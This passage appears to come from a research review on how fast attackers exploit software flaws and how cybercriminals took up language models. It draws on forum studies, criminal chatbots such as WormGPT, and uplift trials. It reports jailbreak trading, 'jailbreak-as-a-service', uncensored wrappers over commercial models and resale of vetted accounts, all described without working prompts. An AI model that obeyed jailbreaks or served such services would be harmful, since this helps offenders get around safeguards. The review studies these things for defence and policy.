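
Allodi and colleagues tested the predictions on data from the antivirus company Symantec about attacks recorded across more than a million machines between 2009 and 2012. They paired each attack with a later one on the same or a similar machine, noted the number of days between them and checked whether both used the same flaw. This produced 2,324,500 records from 1,573 distinct attack signatures, minus 112 that could have referred to more than one flaw.

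For all four types of software studied, pairs of attacks most often targeted the same flaw. A machine became more likely to face an attack on a different flaw than on the old one only after about 800 days. About 20% of attack pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. Attackers also favoured flaws that were easy to exploit.

Attackers used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, an apparent exception to the first prediction. This happened with only one pair of flaws, and the code for one exploit was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other. The second exploit therefore took almost no extra work, which is the condition under which the model predicts an attacker will add one. The results for server software were mixed.

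The 800 days measure how long an old exploit stays in service, not the time from disclosure to first attack, so they are closest to the milestone of routine use. The statistical model explains only around a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked, and attacks in the data cannot be linked to individual attackers. Allodi and colleagues consider two other explanations for the delays. One is that very few people can write good exploits, although the competitive markets in exploits are evidence against this. The other is that attackers struggle to find suppliers and partners for the rest of the operation.

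Slow patching helps keep old exploits profitable. Moody's, the credit rating company, found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

### Sellers, spies and zero-days

Once an exploit is for sale, attackers who could not have built it themselves can buy it. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) studied a closed Russian cybercrime market where sellers offered 89 exploits for 57 flaws between 2010 and 2017. Most exploits appeared around four months after the flaw was disclosed. For the 55 first-time offerings with usable dates, the median delay was 93 days and the mean was 250 days.

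Exploits that required more work from buyers were available sooner. Standalone exploits, which buyers had to adapt and deliver themselves, went on sale a median of 75 days after disclosure. Exploit kits, which customers rented by the week or month as a working service, took a median of 294 days to include a flaw. Standalone exploits cost about $3,000 on average, while renting a kit cost about $700, so buyers without much skill or money generally waited longer. Symantec had detected mass attacks using 66 of the 78 traded exploits that had been on the market for at least a year.

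New exploits reached the market about 30% faster each year. Part of that trend may come from how the market began, since kits brought in a large stock of exploits in 2011, their first year. The study also excluded zero-days, so it could not detect attackers acting before disclosure.

State-linked and other highly skilled groups move faster, but they also rely on old flaws. For *Software Updates Strategies* (2022), Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci compiled public reports on 86 such groups and more than 350 of their campaigns between 2008 and 2020. Of the 162 campaigns that used a software flaw, 119 used only flaws that were already public. However, the groups first used about 40% of the 118 flaws before publication, 27% within a month afterwards, and about a tenth more than a year later. The reports dated most events only to the month, so a gap of a few days could count as one month or none.

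Those groups leave defenders little time. Di Tizio and colleagues estimated that a company that installed every update to five common products as soon as it came out would still have been open to about 22% of the campaigns targeting those products. A company that waited a month would have been open to at least 58%.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises a study in which Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million machines for zero-day attacks and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. A small group had kept each flaw to itself until publication made it available to everyone else. This is the strongest evidence in the data on software flaws that a release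 date can matter even when the most capable attackers already have what is being released.

### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of the time between a software flaw's publication and its first use by attackers range from less than zero, meaning attackers used it before publication, to more than two years. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things.

| Study | Lag measured | Sample | Result |
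|---|---|---|---|
| Householder and colleagues | Disclosure to public exploit code | 3,164 flaws with public code, out of 75,807 | Median 2 days, mean 91 |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Disclosure to first public exploit code on record | 1,337 flaws that attackers also used | Median 610 days |
| Charrier and Weiner | Patch to first known attack | 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 and exploited, 97 of them as zero-days | Mean 5 days |
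| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Disclosure to first evidence of attack | 2,389 exploited flaws | Median 298 days |
| Allodi | Disclosure to sale | 55 exploits on one market | Median 93 days, mean 250 |
| Allodi and colleagues | Old exploit in use until attacks on other flaws are likelier | Over a million machines | About 800 days |

Householder and colleagues report a median of 2 days and a mean of 91 for the same flaws. A few very slow cases can raise the mean far above the time for a typical flaw, which the median describes. If nine flaws each take 2 days and a tenth takes 892, the median is 2 days and the mean is 91. Zero-days can also make the mean misleading because they count as negative numbers. Suppose attackers use five flaws 30 days before the patch and five others 20 days after it. The mean is −5 days, although no flaw was attacked near that date. If attackers instead use one of the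 later five 30 days before the patch, the mean falls to −10 days, even though attackers who wait for the patch are no faster.

A time-to-exploit figure normally covers only the flaws that attackers used, not the ones they ignored. Histories of crime similarly tend to leave out tools that never caught on.

Charrier and Weiner considered their lags conservative, because companies rarely publish the date of a first attack, and some give only the month or quarter. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used open catalogues, and 2,401 of their 3,756 attack dates are the day a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, so the attacks may have begun long before. Only 875 dates come from a first detection by a decoy machine or similar sensor. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first attempt, 40% of the attack dates were actually days when someone had published exploit code. Correcting this cut the number of flaws apparently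 exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

Householder and colleagues found a median of 2 days to public exploit code, while Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 610 days. Incomplete records also explain this difference. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy recorded an exploit only when it appeared in one well-known archive or in certain online channels, so they would have missed an earlier publication elsewhere. The two studies also covered different sets of flaws.

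Time to exploit depends only on when the first attacker uses a flaw, however long others take. In 2025, at least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint as zero-days, and three more followed after the patches came out in late July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The time to exploit for those flaws would be negative, even though most of the known groups attacked after the patches were released.

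Even allowing for unreliable dates, the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first evidence of an attack varies widely. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, a quarter of the flaws exploited after disclosure had evidence of an attack within 28 days, and another quarter had none for at least 3.6 years.

### How much of the recent fall is due to AI

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, produces the best-known series on the average time from a patch to the first known attack. The average was 63 days for 2018–19, 44 for 2020, 32 for 2021–22, 5 for 2023 and −1 for 2024, according to *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a post on a personal website. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the latest average at −7 days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch.

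Most of this fall came too early for AI to be a likely cause. The average had already dropped by 31 days when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By 2023 it had dropped by 58 of the eventual 70 days. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) dates the first demonstration of an AI agent exploiting real, recently published flaws to April 2024. That agent, built on GPT-4, exploited 13 of 15 flaws when it had their descriptions, but only one without them.

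Since 2023 the average has fallen below zero, which requires many zero-days in the sample. The drop may therefore reflect a growing share of zero-days more than faster exploitation of published flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that Google counted 90 zero-days in use in 2025, but argues that known flaws and slow patching remain central to most break-ins.

Mayoral-Vilches, who works for a company that develops AI security agents, cites an even steeper fall based on 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits. The median time from disclosure to public exploit code fell from 771 days for flaws from 2018 to 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for 2025. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that this time was already getting shorter before AI agents arrived. Some of the fall may also be an artefact, because exploits that take a long time to appear may not exist yet for recent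 flaws. If half of the exploits for each year's flaws appeared at once and half after two years, a count in early 2026 would find an average delay of one year for flaws from 2018 and zero for flaws from 2025, even though nothing had changed.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by the investment firm a16z, describes a campaign that began on August 31. One person used a few hundred AI agents running on a cheap open-weight model to attack two software flaws that had been public for four days. Starting with nothing prepared, the attacker made the first break-in in less than four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools.

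The first attack came four days after disclosure, which is about the average that Charrier and Weiner found for 2023. The campaign was unusual because one person reached hundreds of victims so quickly, without waiting for a seller to package the exploit. If such cases become common, AI may shorten the time from disclosure to mass exploitation much more than the time to first exploitation. A single campaign cannot establish that trend, and the operator may have been more skilled than most.

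Other reports also suggest that exploitation is getting faster, but they don't establish how much criminals have sped up. In September, Schneier quoted a software developer whose AI agents had found an exploit from little more than a rumour of a flaw, before the patch was public (*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, 2026). This shows what AI agents can do, but no criminal was involved. In November, Google found an AI tool designed to turn security patches into exploits (Laurente-Ticong, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, 2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly flaws are discovered and exploited.

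Nobody has yet measured how much AI has contributed to the fall in time to exploitation. Doing so would require comparing similar flaws from before and after capable models became available, using the same kind of date for each. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense? (2026)* studied companies that had early access to a powerful model through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but found too few attacks on the flaws those companies disclosed to estimate the time to exploitation. AI probably explains little of the fall up to 2023, and its share of the fall since then is unknown.

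### From flaws to AI models

Some attackers exploit published flaws quickly and others later, and misuse of a newly released AI model could well follow a similar pattern. A few skilled people would try the model within days, while most offenders would keep their existing methods until those became unprofitable or someone sold a convenient service. A trial period with little misuse would therefore be reassuring only about the skilled few.

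The number of days attackers take to exploit a software flaw is harder to apply to AI models. An n-day exploit loses value as owners patch their systems, so an attacker who wants the most victims has to hurry. A downloaded model keeps working, and people can start using it years later. The fast group therefore has less reason to rush with a model than with a flaw, and the slow group has no deadline.

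How long attackers take to adopt a new method routinely also depends on how quickly the old one stops working. Patching gradually makes an old exploit useless, but a fraudster can keep using the same script as long as it fools people. The phishing kits that barely changed in 15 years suggest that some offenders could go much longer than 800 days before they need a language model.

However, a model differs from a single new exploit because it can reduce the up-front work and expense of building many exploits, which make the work-averse attacker wait. The 800-day figure dates from 2009–2012, when people had to write exploits by hand, and could be far too long for attackers who can get a new one for a few dollars. That depends on why attackers delayed. A capable model removes the obstacle if they lacked skill or money, but the delay may largely remain if they lacked trustworthy partners and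 ways to collect the proceeds.

The share of flaws that attackers use is an even poorer guide. Attackers can ignore 99% of flaws because the other 1% are enough for them, and most flaws affect only one product. A general-purpose model has many possible uses, so the fact that attackers use few flaws does not mean that criminals will ignore most models.

These measurements all concern people who break into computers, usually for money or for a state. The work-averse model gives no reason to expect delay from someone who uses an easy image generator to harass people, because they have no older exploit to keep using and almost no upfront investment to recover.

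## What underground forums show about the uptake of language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, which gives researchers a clear starting date for measuring how quickly cybercriminals took up language models. Many cybercriminals talk on underground forums, where they sell stolen data and hacking tools, ask for help and show off. Three groups of researchers have studied what forum members wrote about AI. Hughes and colleagues followed the discussion for more than three years. Dupont and colleagues examined how offenders judged the technology during seven months of 2025. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) compares communities that specialise in different parts of fraud.

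### Topics in the three years after ChatGPT

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for words such as "GPT", "prompt" and "OpenAI". They kept the 97,895 matching threads (opening posts with all their replies) that began between November 1, 2022 and December 10, 2025. Software grouped similar threads into 122 topics, and the researchers picked out 11 that concerned AI.

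In the first months after ChatGPT came out, as rival chatbots appeared, forum users started threads about chatbot quality, automatic article writing, AI in web search and the detection of AI text. Threads about jailbreaks, reselling OpenAI credit and WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, became more common a few months later. The delay is plausible, since people had to run into refusals, bans and usage limits before they would pay to get round them. Interest in coding assistants grew later still, and in mid-2025 users began to worry much more about AI taking their jobs. Voice cloning was a small, steady topic throughout.

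The 11 topics never produced more than 100 threads in a month. That count is too low because the software left many threads without a topic, including 43.7% of those on six boards devoted to AI. The topic counts are therefore better evidence of when interest changed than of how much interest there was.

A decline in forum activity can also be misleading. Discussion of automatic article writing peaked early and then fell for the rest of the period. Hughes and colleagues suspect that users swapped advice while they were learning the method and had less to discuss once it worked. If so, forum threads show when offenders are learning to use a tool, and discussion may decline just as its use becomes routine.

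Hughes and colleagues used a language model to classify the threads, and it labelled 97.3% of them "other". They had asked it to look for AI-assisted coding and hacking, so "other" could include AI-written spam, fake dating profiles and much else. The figure therefore doesn't show that hardly anyone was using AI for crime. The researchers then read the 2,603 threads that the model had not labelled "other" and found that about a fifth were irrelevant. The model had also given these threads more detailed labels, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, but these were almost always wrong, and the researchers drew no numerical conclusions from them.

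The main findings come from two researchers who read 3,203 threads: 2,603 selected by the classifier and 600 they sampled at random, half of them spread across the topics. One of the two also read over 20,000 other discussions. The random threads were essential because the classifier's selection alone made it look as if forum users talked mostly about coding with AI.

### Skilled users gained most

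Most people who reported real benefits could already program. They used chatbots to find errors, look up syntax and write routine code, often for a lawful job or a hobby. Novices struggled to know what to ask for and could not tell which part of the answer was broken. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw, and no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model.

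This fits the earlier evidence that most offenders copy others' work. A beginner who can download a working script has little reason to generate one that may not work. Many beginners also come to the forums for company and a sense of belonging, which a chatbot doesn't provide.

Language models were more useful in schemes that already relied on bulk text. Forum users filled websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, ran social media bots, and ran romance scams on more victims at once. A typical small scheme brought in a few hundred dollars a week and still needed a lot of manual editing. AI also hurt some of these businesses. Users complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and that lonely people who might once have fallen for a romance scam were talking to chatbots instead.

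Reports of time saved are weak evidence even when sincere. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI tools to speed them up but took 19% longer with them. Today's tools are far better, but the experiment is a reason not to accept a forum user's estimate without other evidence.

### Wider use for coding from January 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to July 10, 2026 and read another 575 threads. The main change was that forum users took up Claude, Anthropic's model, for coding on a large scale from January. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced that they had finished a program with AI, then found they couldn't make money from it.

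Routine use for coding therefore began about three years after ChatGPT came out. The models of early 2026 were much better at programming than the first ChatGPT, and forum users adopted them at about the same time as the software industry did. Measured from the release of a model that was good enough, the lag was probably a matter of months. The three-year wait is therefore a poor guide to the next release, which offenders may adopt quickly if the model is strong.

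A forum study can go out of date within months, and Hughes and colleagues changed their wording as the evidence changed. In the abstract of the version accepted for a conference in June 2026, they wrote that criminals were not widely using AI as a "skill multiplier" for cybercrime-specific coding. In the later version, they dropped that phrase from the abstract, described the tools as multiplying the skills of people who already have some, and applied their finding of little disruption only to the technical side of cybercrime.

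AI may also increase cybercrime without any offender using it. The University of Edinburgh's research summary *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* notes that many forum users feared losing their day jobs in IT, and that such job losses could push them and others further into crime.

### Doubts and barriers in 2025

Dupont and colleagues searched the records of Flare Systems, a company that monitors cybercrime forums, for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025. The search returned 12,707 threads. After checking summaries for relevance, they kept 163 conversations, in which 1,661 people posted 2,264 messages on 21 forums. Some forums were open to beginners, while others admitted members only by invitation or after vetting. The researchers rated the technical level of 39.9% of the conversations as low and 31.9% as high.

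They sorted the material partly by Rogers's five steps and concluded that malicious use of AI was still at a stage of "experimental curiosity". A small core of innovators were still arguing about whether to use ordinary or criminal products, whether to run models on their own machines, and which crimes AI suited best. Fraud looked more promising to them than writing malware.

Worries made up 17.6% of the coded material. Half of that was scepticism from users who said that the models wrote code full of mistakes and could not handle complex tasks, or that the criminal chatbots were a marketing stunt. Some users complained that AI-written posts were ruining the forums. Others assumed that AI companies kept records and helped the police, and suspected that a criminal service might be a police trap or contain a backdoor that let the seller take what they had stolen. A few rejected AI as a crutch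 for people without talent.

Several of these doubts correspond to the attributes in Rogers's model. A free chatbot is easy to try, which should speed up adoption. But its advantage over existing methods was disputed, using it conflicted with the need for secrecy, and offenders who succeeded with it had good reason to keep quiet, so others could not learn from them.

Dupont and colleagues think Rogers's model needs an extra set of factors for criminals, which they call "change retardants". Examples include rumours, fear of betrayal and well-publicised failures. They suggest that police could exploit these by discrediting sellers, flooding markets with useless products, or planting stories about offenders whose use of AI exposed them. Such tactics could lengthen the adoption lag without keeping a model from honest users, but they would probably do little to stop a harasser who uses a public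 tool and never reads a forum.

This sample contains only conversations about AI, so it can't show how much offenders cared about AI compared with other things. The security company Sophos made a rough comparison in late 2024. Its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* counted fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year on one prominent Russian-language forum, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. The forum's section for buying and selling access to companies' networks had over 600 threads.

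### How AI spread through a fraud forum

Dread is a large English-language forum modelled on Reddit and accessed through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Sundriyal and colleagues collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine of its communities, from February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud, from acquiring hacking tools to laundering the proceeds, and searched the text for 32 AI-related terms. Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3%, contained any of these terms.

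The paper reports that AI mentions rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards, a twentyfold increase. The second figure comes from dividing by 35 months, but the stated period, December 2022 to January 2026, has 38. Dividing by 38 gives 26.8 a month, a nineteenfold increase. The table uses 38 months.

| Stage of fraud | AI mentions before ChatGPT (58 months) | AI mentions after (38 months) | Change in monthly rate |
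|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and skills | 14 | 668 | 73 times higher |
| Stolen card data | 6 | 90 | 23 times higher |
| Fraud methods | 58 | 228 | 6 times higher |
| Forged identities | 5 | 25 | 8 times higher |
| Carrying out fraud against banks | 0 | 3 | First mention after 18 months |
| Laundering | 0 | 5 | First mention after 27 months |
| All stages | 83 | 1,019 | 19 times higher |

Part of the increase was inevitable, because the most common term, with 375 matches, was "ChatGPT", which nobody could have written before the product had a name. The differences between communities are more informative. The hacking community produced 62% of AI mentions. Posts about AI there drew no more replies than other posts, but in the communities for stolen card data they drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues interpret this as a novelty effect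 that had already worn off among the hackers.

They also conclude that AI reached the people who carry out fraud after 18 months and the launderers after 27. These lags are much less certain than they look, because the first depends on three mentions and the second on five. If three mentions fell at random within the 38 months, there would be about a 15% chance that none came in the first 18. For five independent mentions, the chance that none came in the first 27 months would be only about 0.2%. But all five laundering mentions were comments rather than opening posts, so they could have come from a single discussion, in which case the chance would be 29%.

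The lags also apply to communities rather than individual users. Of the 2,065 users who posted in the bank fraud community, 1,156 also posted in the fraud methods communities, where AI was a topic from the start. Someone could have learned about ChatGPT there in early 2023, used it against a bank that summer and never mentioned it in the banking community. The figures show that AI was slow to become a topic in the banking and laundering communities, but not when their members began to use it.

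### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT was one of the first chatbots sold specifically for crime. Its seller advertised it on HackForums, a large English-language forum, as an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". Krebs on Security (2023) identified its main developer as a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who said about 200 customers had paid for it. Licences cost between €500 and €5,000. The developer said WormGPT ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model.

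GPT-J's weights had been public since 2021, well over a year before a criminal service based on them went on sale. The lag after ChatGPT's release was much shorter. Hughes and colleagues quote an advert worded almost identically to WormGPT's and date it to the first quarter of 2023, at most four months after ChatGPT came out. GPT-J had not changed in the meantime, but ChatGPT had shown a mass audience what a chatbot could do, and its refusals gave sellers a reason to offer one that would not refuse. Anyone watching GPT-J for this kind of misuse during its first year would have seen none, because ChatGPT's later release set it off.

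WormGPT was also sold as a ready-made service before there was much evidence that it worked. Its developer told Krebs on Security that it was no different from any other uncensored model, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak. By August 2023 the developer had blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime. According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), the service closed that same month, after heavy attention from the press and police.

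Imitators had appeared by then, but new products and discussion of them soon declined. In November 2023, Sophos described ten such products, including WormGPT and FraudGPT. Over the following year, it found only three new ones on the forums it watched. Hughes and colleagues saw discussion of criminal chatbots decline from early 2024. Most of what they read was requests for free access and speculation about the future, and they found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with these tools.

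TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* reported in spring 2024 that criminals seemed to have given up training their own models. Instead, they sold "jailbreak-as-a-service", an anonymous connection to a commercial model with a working jailbreak included. The seller of BlackhatGPT published a video of what looked like a new criminal model, but TrendAI found that the product only passed requests to OpenAI. FraudGPT had a detailed advert but looked as if it might be a scam.

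TrendAI explained the slow uptake in much the same way as the work-averse model, and added that criminals prefer small changes because anything unfamiliar brings new risks. It therefore expected disruptive AI attacks to take another 12 to 24 months to become widespread. Hughes and colleagues, whose data run slightly past that period, still found no major disruption of the hacking side of the cybercrime underground.

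Some of the services did work, at least in a basic way. *Malla* (2024), by Lin, Cui and colleagues, used data from 2023 to study 212 criminal services built on language models. The researchers gained access and got services to produce simple malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites. According to Hughes and colleagues, the 212 services relied on only eight underlying systems. If companies controlled access to those systems, they could easily disrupt many services by cutting them off, but nobody can cut off access to a model with open weights.

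The business revived in 2026, with cheaper products. Rapid7 found that services now using the WormGPT name share no code with the original and are often thin layers over models such as xAI's Grok or the open-weight Mixtral. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found one of these copies on sale for $15 or $50 a month. In August, a seller on the forum BreachForums advertised MessiahGPT as an unrestricted service for ransomware, phishing and fraud, with prices starting at $8 a month, according to the blog of Paubox, a vendor. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the researchers who found the service could not verify what it could do.

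Another service, Kriminal.ai, promised customers "no filters, no guardrails" and had five price levels. Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that it had no model of its own and rented access to Grok, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026). One would expect low prices for a product that almost anyone can put together. The prices also mean that most of these sellers depend on somebody else's model, so they can't use one that its developer withholds.

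### The trade in accounts and jailbreaks

Most forum users who adopted AI chose ordinary commercial products. They bought accounts from resellers because they kept reaching usage limits, the provider had banned them, or they didn't want to pay full price. Dupont and colleagues quote an advert offering accounts with a $250-a-month Google subscription for $80 each. Some of the accounts for sale are stolen, and Rapid7 points out that the thief can run up costs for the owner and read whatever the owner has uploaded.

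By 2026, forum users were also trading accounts reserved for vetted security teams. ReliaQuest quotes one user who called these accounts the only stable option, even compared with a more capable model. One seller offered them for $140 each and gradually raised the price to $600, citing high demand. Another user claimed to have already paid $500 for one.

ReliaQuest could not confirm that the seller had any access to sell, and Hughes and colleagues noticed that scams offering fake access to Claude increased in 2026. The adverts still show which kind of access offenders would pay for. If some of the accounts are real, a developer cannot assume that only vetted users have access. Resale is still less damaging than a leak of the weights, because the developer can close a resold account.

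### Whether safeguards slow novices

Hughes and colleagues write as critics of the AI industry, but they report "compelling evidence" that safeguards work. In 2023, forum users shared jailbreaks that succeeded easily. From late 2024, they complained that new ones were hard to find and usually failed within a week. Many turned to open-weight models on their own computers, where an old jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. Those models were slower, needed expensive equipment and gave worse answers.

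ReliaQuest found the same shift. Forum users often chose a weaker model that never refused over a better one that might, and they kept ranked lists of uncensored models. ReliaQuest concludes that safeguards can be worth having even when people get past them, because the safeguards push offenders towards inferior tools.

The benefit depends on how much worse those tools are. AISI estimates that an offender who switches from a closed model to the best open-weight one may lose only four to seven months of progress in hacking ability, though running a large open model still requires expensive hardware. Safeguards also do little to prevent ordinary programming, the most common use on the forums since January 2026, because a request for a customer database or a payment page looks the same whoever makes it.

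The evidence also has no comparison group. Forum users may complain about refusals because refusals stop them, or because they don't want to admit that they wouldn't know what to do with the answer. Hughes and colleagues suggest a better measure, the prices that specialists charge for output that mainstream models refuse to produce. Those prices should stay high if safeguards are working. They proposed this for sexualised images, but it could also apply to text services. Nobody has yet published such a price series.

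### Would real gains show up on the forums?

Forum posts are an imperfect record of what criminals do, because some users boast about things they have never done and others don't mention tools they use daily. Dupont and colleagues warn that some of the posts they read probably came from undercover security analysts, who have to join in to keep their cover. Offenders may also hide their best methods from competitors and the police. *AI in the underground*, Sophos' review of posts up to April 2026, likewise allows that some offenders are testing AI without discussing it.

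Hughes and colleagues argue that successful users would be unlikely to keep quiet, because cybercriminals make money by selling to one another. If language models gave them a large advantage, somebody would be selling tools, services or guides based on it. Booters and ransomware both produced visible markets of this kind. Up to the end of 2025, the researchers found hardly any discussion of AI agents for running a criminal operation, and no market for them on these forums. They did find plenty of evidence of AI use in spam and bot farming, where it was useful, which suggests that their method can detect success.

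The argument is strong for ordinary offenders, but it has two weaknesses. First, a group that profits from a method may earn more by keeping it secret than by selling it, as some attackers do with undisclosed software flaws. Second, a general-purpose model can make the seller unnecessary. When forum users asked for a bot that could browse online shops like a human, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents. Unlike booter customers, who had to buy from criminals, people who want a language model can often go straight to the developer, so the lack of a criminal market may mean that the legal product is good enough.

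Security companies have a commercial reason to overstate criminal use of AI, which secretive offenders conceal. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) reports that Resecurity spotted a darknet chatbot called DIG AI on September 29, 2025. Before the end of the year, Resecurity was describing the chatbot as popular in organised crime circles and warning about the Winter Olympics and the football World Cup. Outsiders would struggle to measure popularity among organised criminals. The sceptical reports from Sophos and TrendAI deserve more weight because they go against those companies' commercial interests.

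Some signs of the market that Hughes and colleagues were looking for have since appeared. From January 2026, Sophos noticed more offers to hire or team up with people who could put AI to work, including from forum members known for recruiting programmers and social engineers. ReliaQuest saw requests for AI call centres and face-swapping software, and several people volunteered to build them. These adverts show that some criminals now expect AI to repay the cost of a specialist, but not that it has done so.

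After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, established forum members also discussed the model at length even though they could not get it, according to Sophos. Some did not believe the claims about its hacking ability, while many others speculated about what such a model could do.

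## Experiments on whether models make unskilled people capable

Beginners on the forums complained that they could not get anything useful out of language models, but their complaints do not show how they would have done without one. Researchers can measure the difference a model makes with an uplift trial, in which they give a model to some volunteers and not to others, and compare how well the two groups do a task that stands in for part of a crime. If models remove the skill barrier, unskilled offenders would no longer have to wait for somebody to sell them a ready-made service.

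### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign the volunteers to a group that can use the model or a control group, which normally gets a computer with ordinary internet access. If people could choose, the most motivated might pick the model, and their extra effort would look like an effect of AI. Both groups attempt the same task, and someone scores the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. The difference between the groups' scores is the uplift.

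The measured effect of a model depends heavily on what the control group has. Suppose 2% of novices can do a task with no help, 20% with a search engine, 28% with a search engine and an open-weight model, and 30% with a search engine and a new model. The success rate with the new model is 15 times the rate with no help, 1.5 times the rate with a search engine alone, and only 1.07 times the rate with a search engine and the open-weight model. A developer deciding whether to release the new model needs the comparison with the open-weight model, because offenders can already download that model. Most trials measure something closer to the comparison with a search engine alone.

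Keeping control groups away from AI is also hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses the model, a true difference of ten percentage points would measure as about eight.

The models can also change during a trial. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. The difficulties the interviewees described included fast-changing models and shifting user skills. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and people, not about AI in general. It also warns that organisations define "uplift" differently. OpenAI, for example, has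 used the word for the improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants.

### Novices and hacking tasks

AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial of 157 people, from novices to the technically trained, that ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half worked without AI. The tasks formed three attack chains, each a series of hacking challenges that made up a complete attack.

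Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. However, most of the trial's estimates of AI's effect on chain completion were statistically insignificant, meaning chance could easily have produced differences of that size.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the model helped people more by giving them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, than by improving their work throughout. Onboarding could still increase crime if many would-be offenders currently give up at the first obstacle. Safeguards slowed participants down. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of those refused had to follow up at least three times.

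How people use a model also matters. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants who were given an AI assistant in a 24-hour university hacking contest. Because everyone had the assistant, the study could not measure uplift, but the researchers could read 2,299 chat messages. Experts gave the assistant detailed technical information, while novices tended to write vague requests and repeat them in the hope of a better answer. Yet some people who knew little about hacking but had plenty of practice with AI got competitive scores, so skill with AI can partly replace skill at hacking.

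### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Two biology trials with models from 2025 produced very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems on a computer. With models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had also attempted four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better by comparison.

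*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work instead. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who spent up to eight weeks on five benign tasks. The main measure was whether they completed a sequence of three of those tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The models came without their usual safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

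The models may still have helped. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a moderate handicap, to 2.62. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the sequence.

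Much of the gap between the two trials' results probably comes from the different kinds of tasks they set. A participant can copy a correct answer from one window to another, but practical work also requires handling equipment and judging what one sees. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

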